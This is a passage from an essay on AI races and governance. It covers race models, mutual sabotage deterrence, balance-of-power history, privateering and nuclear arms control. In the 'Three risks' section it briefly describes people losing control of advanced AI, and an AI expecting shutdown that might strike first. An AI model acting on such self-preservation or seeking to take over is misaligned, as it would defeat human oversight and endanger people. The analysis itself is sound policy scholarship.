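In every column, risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent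 for five.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge. Their result supports concentration only if one team can win the race outright, because they assume that the first AI decides everything. The model doesn't cover the world Dwarkesh expects, in which many companies keep competing indefinitely. It is more relevant to Buterin's worst case, in which one developer's discovery puts it permanently ahead.

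In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model races that vary in how decisive a small lead is. Races are usually more dangerous when a slight advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close drastically reduce safety to win. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is highly decisive.

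A balance of power needs holders of roughly equal capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that whether equality makes a race more dangerous depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the weaker one is. If hostility is moderate, or the weaker rival is not very capable, it leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the weaker rival is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. This complicates a strategy like Amodei's, in which a coalition of democracies tries to stay ahead of its adversaries, because a lead that leaves a hostile rival slightly behind could be more dangerous than either a tie or a very large lead.

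### When rivals can watch and respond

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, is not the prisoner's dilemma that many people describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If a race is dangerous enough, the best reply to a rival that holds back is to hold back too, so each side needs assurance about the other more than it needs a lead.

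Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without a government to make them. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop, from zero to a maximum speed of one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may strike that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's does. Let λ be the effective hazard, a single figure for how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level. The result depends on where λ falls:

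- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn more if they both kept capability in step with safety, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone if its rival always races. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make restraint easier to sustain. But if capability is already far enough ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

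The low-hazard case is a reason not to rely on companies to stop when they become frightened, because a hazard can be too small to change what profit-seeking firms do and still be far larger than the public would accept. The firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they cared about the wider losses.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. AI companies often have stronger models internally than they have released, and a firm that secretly breaks a slowdown gains a head start that lasts until its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is in the middle range, restraint can survive only if the rival finds out soon enough.

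*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart and that further development of the technology creates the danger. If every firm immediately sees when another stops, all of them stop by a definite point. This holds for any number of firms, since each one that stops knows the rest will see it and have reason to follow. If firms learn too slowly that another has stopped, there are equilibria in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. Disaster is also certain if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

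Teams in Armstrong's model are safest when they know nothing, whereas firms in these later models usually need to observe one another to stay safe. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that keep adjusting can match a rival's restraint and respond when it cheats. The difficulty of monitoring every rival is therefore a bigger problem than the number of rivals itself. A handful of companies with huge data centres might be able to monitor one another, but a thousand holders running copied models on private machines almost certainly could not.

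### Attack and defence when both sides spend more

Ben Thompson's case for open models relies on AI being the best defence against AI. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of its models concerns software with N undiscovered flaws. An attacker and a defender each find a random selection of the flaws, in proportion to their effort. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed, so if the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable ones.

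Suppose an attacker and an equally matched defender search a program with ten flaws, and the attacker can use only those the defender misses. If each finds one flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can mass its troops against a gap in a thin line, as Germany did in 1940 by going around France's Maginot Line fortifications, but a defender with enough troops leaves no gap.

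Their model has one attacker, whereas dispersal could produce many. Suppose that ten attackers search the same program independently, each finding five of its ten flaws, and that the defender also finds five. Together, the attackers can expect to find about five flaws that the defender missed, twice as many as one attacker would find alone. If everyone finds nine, the ten attackers can expect to find about one such flaw, compared with 0.9 for a single attacker. A thorough enough defence thus makes the number of attackers almost irrelevant, as dispersal requires. But programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders must find them faster than they appear. Even then, a single remaining flaw might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

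Defence catches up only if a defender who fully covers a point can hold it, and has enough resources to cover every point. Missile defence probably fails this test, since interceptors miss and would get in one another's way if a ship fired enough of them to fill the sky. If an attacker fires ten missiles, the defender fires ten interceptors, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, five missiles get through on average. If each side fires a hundred, fifty get through.

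Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work. Vaccines would leave many gaps in a biological defence. Clean indoor air and good masks might cover more of the possible attacks, because they don't require anyone to guess which pathogen is coming, but their effect would depend on how widely people used them.

A partial shift towards defence may not make states safer. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because deterring an attack then requires heavy arming and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but smaller and quicker, which is little comfort if a quick attack can kill millions of people.

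### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a balance that works through the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. A state that rushes to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it fails or succeeds. It might lose control of the AI, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and use the AI to dominate them.
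2. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it is complete.
3. They have the means to do so, from covert cyber operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres.
4. A state that expects this response will not try for dominance in the first place.

They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

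MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if somebody uses the bomb, but it generally tolerates a rival that owns one. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack before its rival has the weapon, so it must recognise a dangerous project before it is finished and be willing to strike first.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, leaving no conspicuous data centre to watch or destroy. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose making data centres more transparent, but acknowledge that states would have to keep adapting their methods as AI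 evolved.

The threat also needs a red line. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many conflicts but not overcome their nuclear deterrents. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome those deterrents as well. A rival might decide to attack at either point, or earlier. From outside, a training run meant to help the economy could look much like a bid for dominance.

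The red line would be hard to agree on because states may disagree about a project's chance of success. Suppose that sabotage always works and that a state would lose 20 units by attacking, counting the expected retaliation, and 100 if its rival succeeded. It should attack once it thinks the project has more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding. A government that puts the chance at 10 percent will therefore wait, while one that puts it at 30 percent will strike, and the builder may not know which kind it faces. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that states should clearly communicate their escalation ladders, the steps they would take and in what order. They leave the hardest part, setting the thresholds, to diplomacy, and class it as a "wicked" problem, one with no clear boundaries or final solution.

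Critics also doubt that a state would carry out the threat. According to Rendall and colleagues, it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would have states build data centres far from cities. This would save lives in an attack and make the threat more believable, but also make an attack more tempting.

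Even if all these objections have answers, MAIM is still a balance between states. Its members need intelligence services, skilled military hackers and enough strength to survive retaliation. A company that sabotaged a competitor's data centre would be committing a crime. The plan is also meant to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states by having states track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and make AI companies detect malicious users. The result resembles nuclear governance, in which a few powers deter one another and jointly keep the weapon from everyone else.

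### Three risks, and a third contender

Rendall and colleagues bring much of this work together in an October 2026 paper. They argue that a race to superintelligence exposes a country to three risks: a rival might win, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI.

War could come from uncertainty about who is stronger. If AI's effect on military power is hard to judge, both sides may enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state might also fear that a rival's AI would soon locate its submarines or build a perfect missile defence, leaving its nuclear weapons useless. James Fearon, a political scientist and contributor to RAND and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence designed them. But a government can still be quick to fire in a crisis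 because of a mistaken fear.

Balance-of-power theorists usually expect either a balance among states or domination by one of them, but if people lose control of advanced AI, the AI itself might end up in charge. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people and a very capable AI could face a security dilemma. People might fear that the AI would take over, the AI might expect them to shut it down, and each could have reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Governments that dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control.

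In these models, the least cautious developer may also determine the outcome for everyone. In the n-holder calculation, the average p can be a poor guide. If 999 holders each have a yearly risk of 0.001 percent and one has a risk of 10 percent, the total yearly risk is about 11 percent, nearly all of it from one holder. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

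Rendall and his co-authors doubt that the United States and China are already in an all-out race. They don't see the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons work, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. Washington has also loosened some of its export controls on chips. If they are right, American talk of an inevitable race could help bring one about. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where either restraint or racing is possible, depending on expectations.

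Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share research on AI safety to avoid a race. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues warn that when rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, a partial improvement in safety may persuade them to go ahead, which can cancel the benefit or even increase the overall risk. Sharing is easier to justify when rivals are already deploying those technologies, or when the improvement is very large. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest making sharing conditional. In their model, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

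### What the models cannot show

Nobody has measured p, enmity or the hazard rate for advanced AI, and the conclusions can change completely with their values. Even for nuclear weapons, the historical record leaves the hazard rate uncertain. States have held nuclear weapons for roughly 500 years in total, and there has been no nuclear attack since 1945. If each of those years were an independent trial, the record would be consistent with any yearly risk per holder up to about 0.6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With a thousand holders, a yearly risk of 0.6 percent each would almost certainly lead to a catastrophe within a year, while a risk of 0.001 percent each, which is also consistent with the record, would give a 1 percent chance of one.

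The race models also can't show whether concentrated power is better than dispersed power overall. Monopoly looks ideal in Armstrong's model because a sole developer has no rival and so no reason to take risks, and because the model has no term for what the monopolist might do to everyone else. Adding tyranny would require estimating how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and people who disagree about public control would choose very different numbers.

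Each player in these models is also a single decision-maker that controls its own technology. In reality, a company may lose control of its AI models, and governments have factions, so the people who want to sabotage a rival may not be the ones who would face the retaliation. Finally, none of the race models includes a state with the power to license the racers, inspect them and punish the reckless, so they cannot be used to test the arrangement that advocates of public control recommend.

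## The historical record of balances of power and private armed force

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state tries to dominate others, the states it threatens will resist in time to stop it. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist who gave the theory its best-known modern form, thought this had happened "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of his evidence came from Europe after about 1500, where the prediction is fairly accurate. Coalitions eventually stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

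### Eight cases from outside modern Europe

*Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), an article by William Wohlforth and eight colleagues, applies the theory to places it was not built to explain. Its eight case studies span more than 2,000 years. Two deal with Rome, and the others cover the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) present the cases at book length in *The Balance of Power in World History*.

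The researchers looked at outcomes and behaviour separately. To judge outcomes, they asked whether one state gained political and military control over most of the system. By that standard, Rome dominated its world even though the Parthian Empire stayed outside its control. To judge behaviour, they asked whether the threatened states formed alliances, built up their own strength or copied the leader's methods. Separating the two made the test fairer to the theory, since states might have tried to balance and lost.

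One power repeatedly came to dominate. Assyria's neighbours failed to contain it. The kingdoms founded by Alexander the Great's generals did not combine effectively against Rome, and the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another, unifying China by 221 BCE. Wohlforth and colleagues point out that a single clear counterexample refutes a universal law, so eight are more than enough. But because the researchers picked their cases, the eight can't be used to estimate how likely a balance is in a new system.

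Their explanation is more useful for thinking about AI. They conclude that domination is likely when the leading state can govern its conquests well enough to grow stronger from each one, and no new powers enter the system from outside. The second condition mostly didn't hold in Europe, because Russia and later the United States joined its contests from the edges.

A simple calculation shows why the first condition matters. Suppose a state with a strength of 30 faces five others with 14 each, or 70 in total. If it conquers two of them and can use everything they had, it has 58 against 42, and the remaining three can no longer outweigh it. If occupying the two uses up as much strength as it yields, the conqueror still has 30, and the remaining three can stop it. Leadership in AI is probably closer to the first case, because revenue from a leading model pays for more chips and an early lead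 can compound. New entrants are also rare when training a frontier model costs so much, although open-weight models help some catch up.

Kaufman and colleagues list several reasons why threatened states fail to unite. Every state benefits when somebody stops the strongest one, but those that fight bear the losses, so each is tempted to leave the job to others. Some join the rising power for a share of the spoils. Rulers may be unsure which neighbour is the real danger, and a state that allies with a strong distant power against a weaker one next door can end up helping the eventual conqueror. Expansionist states exploit these problems by offering bribes and separate deals. Threatened states can also find it difficult to copy the strongest state's methods, because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt somebody at home powerful enough to block them.

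### Did Europe balance?

Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, doubted that balance-of-power theory describes even Europe. In a 1994 essay, *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory*, he argued that threatened states often hid from the danger, joined the stronger side, or tried to get beyond the contest by agreeing on rules. Prussia hid, making peace with revolutionary France in 1795 and staying neutral for a decade. It then fought in 1806 and lost most of its army within weeks. Bavaria joined the stronger side and fought for Napoleon until 1813. The coalition that finally defeated him formed only after he had wrecked his army in Russia.

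Schroeder credited much of the relative peace after 1815 to the Concert of Europe, the great powers' practice of consulting one another and accepting limits on what each could take. If he was right, Europe's most successful period is poor evidence that a balance of power works without agreed rules.

Defenders of the theory reply that many of the states that submitted to France had no real choice, and that France did lose in the end. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, offer a more careful defence, which drops the claim that the theory is universal. They examined five centuries of alliances and found that states frequently combined against a dominant power on the European continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became rarer and smaller, and more states allied with the leader than against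 it. Levy and Thompson explain this by arguing that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. This is a reasonable defence, but of a much narrower theory than Waltz's. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, also thinks that at most a "weak" variant might survive.

A company that leads in AI looks more like a sea power than a land power, because it sells access to its models and its customers benefit. If the pattern Levy and Thompson found also holds for AI, firms and governments will tend to sign up with the leader instead of paying to build a rival. That may be harmless while the leader wants only customers, but if its aims change, those customers may have no alternative left.

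Kaufman and his co-editors deliberately set aside the question of whether balances keep the peace. The European record isn't encouraging. Britain, Austria and the Dutch Republic fought France for more than a decade after 1701, largely to stop one royal family from controlling both France and Spain. Russia, Prussia and Austria found an easier way to stay level with one another, dividing Poland among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795, until no Poland remained. A balance can thus protect its strongest members while harming everyone else, and most people would not be among the strongest members of a balance among AI companies. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that rough equality is itself dangerous, because major wars tend to come when a dissatisfied challenger is catching up with the leader.

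### When private parties had armies and warships

All of these cases concern states. The closest historical precedent for dispersed private control is the long period in which private parties used military force abroad, often with a government's permission. *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), by the political scientist Janice Thomson, is a history of this period. Until about 1900, according to a review of the book, Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), the state was only one of several accepted sources of international force. Eighteenth-century European armies included many foreign mercenaries. Chartered trading companies could raise troops, build forts and make war. Privateers were privately owned warships licensed by a government, through a letter of marque, to capture enemy merchant ships and keep most of the proceeds.

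Governments liked privateering because it was cheap and because they could deny responsibility when it went wrong, which it often did. When the War of the Spanish Succession ended, thousands of sailors lost their work, and some former privateers became pirates who attacked anyone.

Competition did little to restrain privateers. They made money by capturing merchant ships and had little reason to attack each other, since a privateer carried many guns and little cargo. More privateers therefore meant more danger to merchants but not much more to privateers. The restraints that did exist came from governments, which commonly required captains to post a bond for good behaviour. Captains also had to bring captured ships before a prize court, which could order them to return any taken unlawfully.

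The chartered companies had more reason to fear one another, since they had territory and trade to lose, but they fought anyway. In 1623 officers of the Dutch East India Company on the island of Ambon tortured and executed ten men of the English company, although the two companies had signed a cooperation agreement four years earlier. Between 1749 and 1754 the English and French companies fought a war in southern India by backing rival local princes, while Britain and France were officially at peace. The war ended when the French government recalled the governor who had led the French side.

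The English East India Company later did in India what Rome and Qin had done elsewhere. In 1765 it acquired the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world, and used the money to hire more soldiers. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of roughly 200,000, larger than Britain's. Indian states had real chances to stop it. The Marathas defeated a Company force in 1779, and Mysore destroyed another in 1780. But in 1790 the Marathas and Hyderabad joined the Company in a war against Mysore, which they saw as the nearer threat. The Company conquered Mysore in 1799, with Hyderabad's help, and broke the Marathas' power by 1818.

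Competition among armed companies and states therefore restrained the Company for only a few decades. The British state eventually brought it under control, for mixed motives. Parliament intervened in 1773, after the Company had come close to bankruptcy and needed a loan. Parliament then set up a board to supervise Indian policy in 1784 and ended the Company's remaining trade monopoly in 1833. The Crown took over the Company's territories and army in 1858, after a huge rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers. Britain took 85 years to go from its first serious regulation to full control, although Parliament could legally have revoked the charter at any time. Many members of Parliament owned Company stock or had friends who did. For the people of India, the change replaced one unaccountable ruler with another.

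### How states took private force away

Ending privateering took a bargain between states. Seven powers signed the Declaration of Paris in April 1856, after the Crimean War. Its first rule was that privateering "is, and remains, abolished". Britain had the largest merchant fleet and so the most to lose from privateers. In return for abolition, it accepted rules protecting neutral trade in wartime that its navy had long refused to respect. Most other maritime states soon joined.

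The United States never signed the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned privateering. It had a small navy and had relied on privateers in the War of 1812, so it offered to sign only if the other powers agreed to exempt nearly all private property at sea from capture. When the American Civil War began in 1861, the Confederacy, which was not bound by the declaration, issued letters of marque. But Britain and other neutral countries refused to let either side bring captured ships into their ports. Confederate privateering soon dwindled because privateers had nowhere to sell their captures. In its 1898 war with Spain, the United States announced that it would not use privateers, even though it was not a party to the declaration.

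States also restricted mercenary service. The American Neutrality Act of 1794 made it a crime for people in the United States to enlist in a foreign army or to organise a military expedition against a country with which the United States was at peace. Other governments passed similar laws, in part because citizens who fought abroad could draw their own country into a war.

Thomson attributes the state's monopoly on force to the collective practices of rulers who had each tried to exploit private violence as they competed for wealth and power. On this account, nobody planned the monopoly. Governments found that they could not control the trouble private force created, and learned to hold one another responsible for whatever came from their territory. Critics give more weight to economics. As navies grew, states needed privateers less, and as trade between empires opened up, merchants could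 earn more from commerce than from plunder. The two explanations are compatible, and both make principle seem less important to abolition, since states banned privateering once the most powerful of them had stopped needing it.

The main reason to be careful about using the abolition of privateering as a precedent for AI is that the leading governments in 1856 already had navies that could do the privateers' work. Today, governments depend on companies to build frontier models and would lose a great deal by closing them down. Privateers also had to come into port, where officials could find them. A frontier developer's data centre is just as easy to find, but people can run a copied model on their own machines without coming to officials' attention.

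The abolition also did not last everywhere. NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, reported that wealthy Gulf states had sent mercenaries to fight in Yemen, Syria and Libya. Syria had offered oil and mining rights to companies that recaptured territory, and the Russian firm Evro Polis hired the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, to take oil fields from the Islamic State. In June 2023, Wagner turned on the Russian military leadership. Its men occupied an army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove most of the way to Moscow before their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, accepted a deal that the president of Belarus had brokered. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. Russia had armed Wagner because doing so was convenient and deniable, much as earlier governments had armed privateers.

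### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence is the modern balance that advocates of an AI balance most often have in mind. Waltz thought it worked so well that more countries could safely acquire nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that wars usually start because leaders expect to win with bearable losses. Nuclear weapons make that mistake hard to make, because anyone can see what a few warheads would do to a few cities. Even a small arsenal deters, because an attacker can't be sure of destroying every warhead in a first strike. Waltz expected ruthless or unstable governments to be cautious too, since they want to survive. He favoured a gradual spread but thought a rapid one would be dangerous.

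Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their 1995 book, replied that governments don't make decisions the way Waltz's rational leaders do. Military organisations, with their own habits and interests, control the weapons. Officers are often more inclined than civilians to see war as inevitable, which makes attacking first more attractive. They may neglect the expensive work of ensuring that an arsenal can survive an attack. In any complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, accidents that nobody has planned for will happen.

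Sagan had found many such accidents in American records. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded because of faulty wiring, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that a war had started. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

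In the earlier calculation with n holders, p was each holder's yearly risk. Waltz argues that p falls when a holder's rivals also have the bomb. Sagan argues that much of p comes from accidents and bad organisation, which deterrence doesn't reduce. Both can cite evidence from South Asia. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, the kind of accident Sagan's theory predicts, and Pakistan held its fire, as Waltz's theory predicts.

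Even if Waltz is right, his argument applies only to rulers who have a country to lose and whose enemies know where it is. An AI company might partly meet this condition because it has offices and data centres to lose, but a terrorist cell with a copied model does not meet it at all.

### What the statistics can show

Robert Rauchhaus tested the claims of both sides in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009). He used about 600,000 observations, each showing whether a pair of countries had a military dispute or a war in a given year from 1885 to 2000. He controlled for other influences on conflict, such as distance, alliances and trade. He found that when both countries had nuclear weapons, the odds of war were much lower but smaller clashes were more likely. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Two countries that are confident neither will start a nuclear war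 may feel freer to fight on a small scale. When only one country had nuclear weapons, both disputes and wars were more likely.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller objected that the first result was a product of the method. Taken literally, Rauchhaus's estimate meant that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. No such pair had fought a war in his data, and the usual statistical models fail when an outcome never occurs in one group. The best-fitting estimate of the odds is then zero, and the software reports whatever tiny number it has reached when it stops. Using methods suited to this problem, Bell and Miller found that pairs with two nuclear powers did not differ significantly from pairs with none in either war or smaller clashes. Pairs with one nuclear power had more low-level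 conflict but not more war. They suggest that countries pursue wider interests once they have the bomb.

"No significant difference" means that there is too little evidence to tell whether nuclear weapons have an effect, as a rough calculation shows. By 2000, pairs of nuclear-armed states had accumulated about 750 pair-years, depending on when one dates the Israeli, Indian and Pakistani arsenals. Suppose that, without nuclear weapons, these pairs would have gone to war once in every 2,000 pair-years. Their chance of avoiding war throughout would then have been 69 percent, so their peace would be no surprise. If they would have fought once in every 100 pair-years, the chance would have been about 0.05 percent, and the peace would be strong evidence for deterrence. The higher rate of war is probably more realistic for hostile great powers, and the lower rate is more realistic for allies such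 as Britain and France, but the statistics can't show what any of these countries would have done without the bomb.

A single event can also change the answer. In 1999, about a year after both India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into the Indian-held part of Kashmir near the town of Kargil. The Correlates of War project, which maintains the standard list of wars, counts the fighting as a war. Including it gives a rate of one war in 750 pair-years, which is higher than one in 2,000. But India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control and the fighting stayed local, roughly as a believer in deterrence would expect.

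The disagreement about pairs of states where only one has nuclear weapons may matter more for AI than the one about pairs where both do, because any balance among AI powers would probably start with one of them in front. If Rauchhaus is right, war is most likely before the others catch up, whereas Bell and Miller's findings suggest that the weaker side should expect more pressure and more small confrontations, but not necessarily a war.

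### The Petrov alarm

The false alarm of 26 September 1983 is a reason to discount the best-known argument for deterrence, which is that there has been no nuclear war since 1945. Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow when the early-warning satellite system reported five incoming missiles. Relations with the United States were terrible, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov had minutes to decide, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

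Petrov's role is easy to exaggerate. He had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors could have noticed the same oddities, and within minutes the radars would have confirmed that no missiles were coming. Nobody knows how likely his superiors were to fire before then. If the Cold War had produced ten alarms as serious as this one, each with a one in twenty chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war all ten times would still have been about 60 percent, and people who lived through them might well have concluded that deterrence was reliable.

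As the earlier estimate of risk per holder showed, the peaceful years since 1945 are compatible with very different levels of danger. The record also covers a small group of nuclear-armed states. That group stayed small partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the record reflects public control as well as deterrence.

The record shows fairly well that governments with nuclear weapons have been reluctant to use them deliberately. Petrov's false alarm was a different kind of danger, which deterrence had helped to create. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would destroy their missiles in the ground, so they wanted to be able to launch on a few minutes' warning, which left little time to discover that a warning was false. The computer had rated its report as highly reliable. Petrov dismissed the warning because of his own doubts, and later said that he had been about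 half sure.

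## How nuclear treaties and inspections work, and their record

The present system of nuclear treaties and inspections followed a much more ambitious plan. In early 1946 the US State Department asked a small group of consultants how the world could keep atomic energy from being used in war. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas. The group reported to a committee led by Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official.

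### International ownership and the Soviet refusal

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, concludes that inspection could not be the main safeguard if each country ran its own atomic industry and merely promised not to make bombs. The report's consultants had first tried to design an inspection system but gave up. Rival governments would come as close to breaking the promise as they could, and inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for.

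The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should do all the dangerous work. It would control uranium mining, run the plants that made bomb material and conduct all research on explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as running research reactors, under licence. This would have made cheating much easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant not run by the Authority would have been a violation, whatever its owner said about its purpose.

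The consultants also planned for the possibility that a government might break with the Authority and seize the plants on its own soil. Atomic Archive's text of the plan therefore includes a proposal to place plants and stockpiles where they would preserve a strategic balance among nations. The plan for public ownership was more sweeping than anything governments have since adopted, yet it still relied on a balance of power as a fallback.

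President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the Authority but added punishments, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the whole system of control was working.

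Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, he proposed that countries outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violations within six. Each plan would have made the other side take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up control of its uranium under Baruch's plan while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Soviet Union also had good reason to keep its veto, since most members of the United Nations sided with the United States.

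*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, from the Wilson Center, uses papers from Stalin's archive to show that Soviet officials knew their position looked weak. One of their scientific advisers warned in October 1946 that they seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin then approved a call for international inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he kept it going throughout the talks. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

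Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this that, in AI too, rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. That is probably right, but a fairer plan might have failed too. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The sense of international crisis created by the bomb was not enough to produce an agreement, though Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that governments took such radical ideas seriously only because of it.

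### The bargain of 1968

By 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed on little else, both wanted the number to stop there, and they drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty, whose text is on the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, works as an exchange:

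- States with nuclear weapons must not give them to anyone or help others make them, and all other members must not make or accept them (Articles I and II).
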